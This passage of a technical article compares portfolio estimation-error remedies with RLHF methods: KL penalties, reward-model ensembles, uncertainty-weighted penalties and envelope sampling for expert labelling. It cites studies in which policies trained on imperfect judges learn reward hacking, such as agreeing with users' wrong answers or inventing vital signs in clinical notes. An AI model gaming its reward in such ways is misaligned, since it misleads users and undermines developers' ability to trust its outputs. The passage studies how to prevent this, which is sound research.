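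Linear shrinkage averages the sample covariance matrix with a simpler one, such as one in which every pair of shares has the same correlation. Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample's uncorrelated combinations of assets but corrects the variance of each separately. Ledoit and colleagues combined the nonlinear version with a model of how risk changes over time. They tested more than 60 signals that might predict which shares do best, comparing an optimised portfolio with the usual practice of sorting shares into groups. Optimisation more than doubled the average t-statistic, a measure of how clearly a portfolio's average return differs from zero. Because t-statistics grow with the square root of time, this is equivalent to having about four times as many years of data. The gain is also far larger than the 11% that a perfect sort into fifths loses by discarding sizes.

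A ban on short positions works in a related way. Jagannathan and Ma showed in 2003 that, for a minimum-variance portfolio, it has the same effect as lowering the estimated covariances of the assets the investor would otherwise have shorted.

Rodriguez Dominguez combined both remedies in the earlier test on 1,350 bonds and measured each portfolio's return on the day after its estimation window. The last three columns give the share of periods in which the portfolio's Sharpe ratio differed significantly from that of equal weights.

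| | Average Sharpe ratio | All periods | Calm markets | Volatile markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance, shorts allowed | −0.65 | 23.9% | 46.6% | 1.1% |
| Sample covariance, no shorts | 0.30 | 24.6% | 48.4% | 0.7% |
| Shrunk covariance, shorts allowed | 1.18 | 28.7% | 46.2% | 11.2% |
| Shrunk covariance, no shorts | 1.48 | 51.7% | 62.0% | 41.4% |

Shrinkage accounts for most of the improvement, raising the Sharpe ratio by 1.83 with short positions and 1.18 without them, more than the ban on short positions adds in either case. The comparison with equal weights is less informative than it looks because the test counts a difference in either direction, so optimisation may have done worse in some of the 51.7%. The 557 periods also overlap heavily, since the data contain only 809 days after the first estimation window.

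Equal weights are hard to beat. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared them with 14 optimising methods on seven datasets, and none was consistently better. They calculated that optimising 25 US share portfolios on past averages would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform equal weights. The way the study made the comparison may partly explain these results. Paskaramoorthy and colleagues point out that the study did not let investors hold cash, which meant rescaling the weights of methods designed for investors who can, and that this changes how the methods amplify errors. For example, if the original weights add up to almost zero, dividing by their sum makes them all very large.

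Equal weights do well when nearly all assets have positive expected returns and nobody can tell which are better. They rely only on expected returns being positive, so they can't help an investor who needs to know which assets to avoid.

Developers need these two repairs less, because they can measure how answers vary together by sampling from the reference policy as often as they like, and because a policy has no short positions.

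### Limiting the damage from rare errors

A limit on the KL divergence protects against errors that nobody has found. If one answer in a thousand is bad before training, no policy with a KL divergence of 0.1 or less can give bad answers more than 3.7% of the time, whatever the reward model's scores. At 0.5, the maximum is 13%. But the same limits apply to excellent answers that are equally rare. Developers often set the KL penalty too low. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but made the policy win more comparisons.

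Stopping early has much the same effect, if the developer knows when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method finds the settings at which the true reward peaks, for best-of-n sampling and two variants. One variant, soft best-of-n, chooses randomly among the n answers, favouring those with higher scores. HedgeTune requires true scores for a sample of answers, and the sample can miss rare bad answers. If one answer in a thousand is bad, a sample of 500 from the reference policy has a 61% chance of containing no bad ones, and the estimated true reward then never falls as optimisation increases.

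Another approach gives less credit to uncertain scores. Developers often train several reward models and look at how much they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 4, 1 and 1, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2, but its lowest score is 1 and its variance is 2. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting half the variance, favours the second answer.

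Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, turn this into a portfolio problem. They assume that each score r̃(y) equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ²(y). If training changes the answers' probabilities by d(y), the estimated gain is Σ d(y)r̃(y), with variance Σ σ²(y)d(y)². They maximise the estimated gain subject to a limit on this variance. As with the chi-squared penalty, each answer is an asset, but its risk is now the uncertainty of its score rather than its rarity.

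In practice they weight each answer's contribution to the KL penalty by its variance. They give the best policy as proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r̃(y)/(βσ²(y))) and liken the exponent to the Sharpe ratio. It is closer to Markowitz's position size, μ/(γσ²), since the Sharpe ratio divides by σ. The formula also needs correcting, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt should change nothing, but here it favours answers with a low variance. Solving the problem with the requirement that probabilities sum to one gives the exponent (r̃(y) − λ)/(βσ²(y)) − 1, where λ is chosen to meet that requirement.

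To test the method, 40 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, were trained with the variance-weighted penalty and 40 with ordinary PPO, at similar KL divergences. A stronger reward model scored the results.

| | Average reward | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Variance-weighted penalty | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Banerjee and Gopalan conclude that the cautious policies are more stable. Their theory predicts that these policies have a lower risk of ending up worse than the reference policy, but the risk appears higher in these results. If the results are normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies fell below the reference policy's average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The average gain divided by its standard deviation, the equivalent of a Sharpe ratio, is 0.27 for the cautious policies and 0.61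 for the ordinary ones.

Disagreement between reward models also reveals only the errors they don't share. Banerjee and Gopalan's ten reward models were small output layers on the same frozen network, so they would tend to make the same errors. Using different base models helps reveal some of these. The Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models of Wang and colleagues would have disagreed about invented details stated confidently, but neither gave lower scores to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion.

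Later work has mostly refined how developers measure the uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) runs a larger comparison, with 80 policies of each kind per model, and takes the variance either from an ensemble or from a prompted language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* attaches a calibrated range to each score to stop GRPO from amplifying the doubtful ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* replaces the single score with a probability distribution. One of its two approaches guards against errors in that distribution, using a penalty measured by KL divergence. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², this gives the mean-variance objective again, with a reward of m − s²/(2τ), where a smaller τ means more caution.

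### Labelling the answers that training will favour

The most direct repair is to find the errors and correct them. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new human comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. This is expensive because each round needs new labels and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which answers an expert should label if there is only one chance to correct an automatic judge before the final training.

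They first bound the regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best attainable "true reward minus β × KL":

regret ≤ (η/2) × C × (variance of the corrected judge's errors on the labelled kind of answers).

C measures how much more common an answer can be in a policy than among the answers chosen for labelling. It is the largest such ratio for any answer across the trained policy, the ideal policy and every policy on the path between them. In the model with one bad answer in a thousand, training on the uncorrected judge at η = 10 raises the share of bad answers to 96%, so labelling the original model's answers makes C about 957. Labelling equal numbers of good and bad answers would make it at most 2.

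Nobody knows the ideal policy in advance, so the method considers every reward function within a set distance of the judge's scores. For each answer, it computes the highest probability the answer could have after training on any of these functions. These maxima together form the "envelope", and the method selects answers for labelling in proportion to them, which provably minimises the worst-case C.

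The calculation is simpler than it sounds. Let s be an answer's probability under a policy trained on the current judge, and suppose that the judge's errors differ by at most S between any two answers. The maximum is then s × w(s), where

w(s) = 1/(s + (1 − s)e^(−ηS)).

With ηS = 2, the weight w is 1.1 for an answer that the trained policy gives 90% of the time and 6.9 for one that it gives 1% of the time. A developer can therefore train a trial policy on the current judge, generate answers from it and keep each with a probability proportional to w. The experts then label the kept answers, which are like those that training favours but include a larger share of the less common ones.

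The researchers tested this in the two experiments described earlier, one on agreement with users' wrong answers and one on clinical notes. The table shows results after 256 labels in the first experiment, and after eight labels and 64 training steps in the second. A stronger language model rated the notes' quality.

| Answers labelled | Wrong answers | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes |
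|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no training) | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| From the original model | 33.5% | 15.1% | 0.589 |
| From the trial policy | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.680 |
| From the envelope | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.666 |

Most of the benefit comes from simply labelling the trial policy's answers. On clinical notes, the extra weighting didn't help, and notes produced after training with envelope labels had about one more unsupported claim each than those produced after training with the trial policy's labels. Across three runs, 17 of the 24 notes chosen by each method were the same. The weighting did help in the other experiment, where labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from the trial policy and more than 14,000 from the original model.

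The weighting matters most when a judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts. The trial policy then produces mainly the most overrated kind, and when that kind's score is corrected, the policy switches to the next most overrated. In a simulation with four such kinds, regret was about 4.0 with no correction, above 3.4 with 64 labels from the trial policy, and below 0.2 with 64 labels from the envelope.

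Envelope sampling assumes that the judge is roughly right, which a developer usually can't check. It also needs more labels when optimisation is strong. At η = 8, the policy still gave wrong answers 47% of the time after 64 envelope labels. In the clinical experiment, envelope sampling prevented harm but barely improved the notes. After 128 training steps, only 1.0% of them had three or more invented vital signs, but their quality had risen only to 0.658.

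Investors can't buy labels like these, because no expert can look up an asset's true expected return. They have to wait for returns, and for an asset with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, they need about 44 years of data before the average return reaches a t-statistic of 2.
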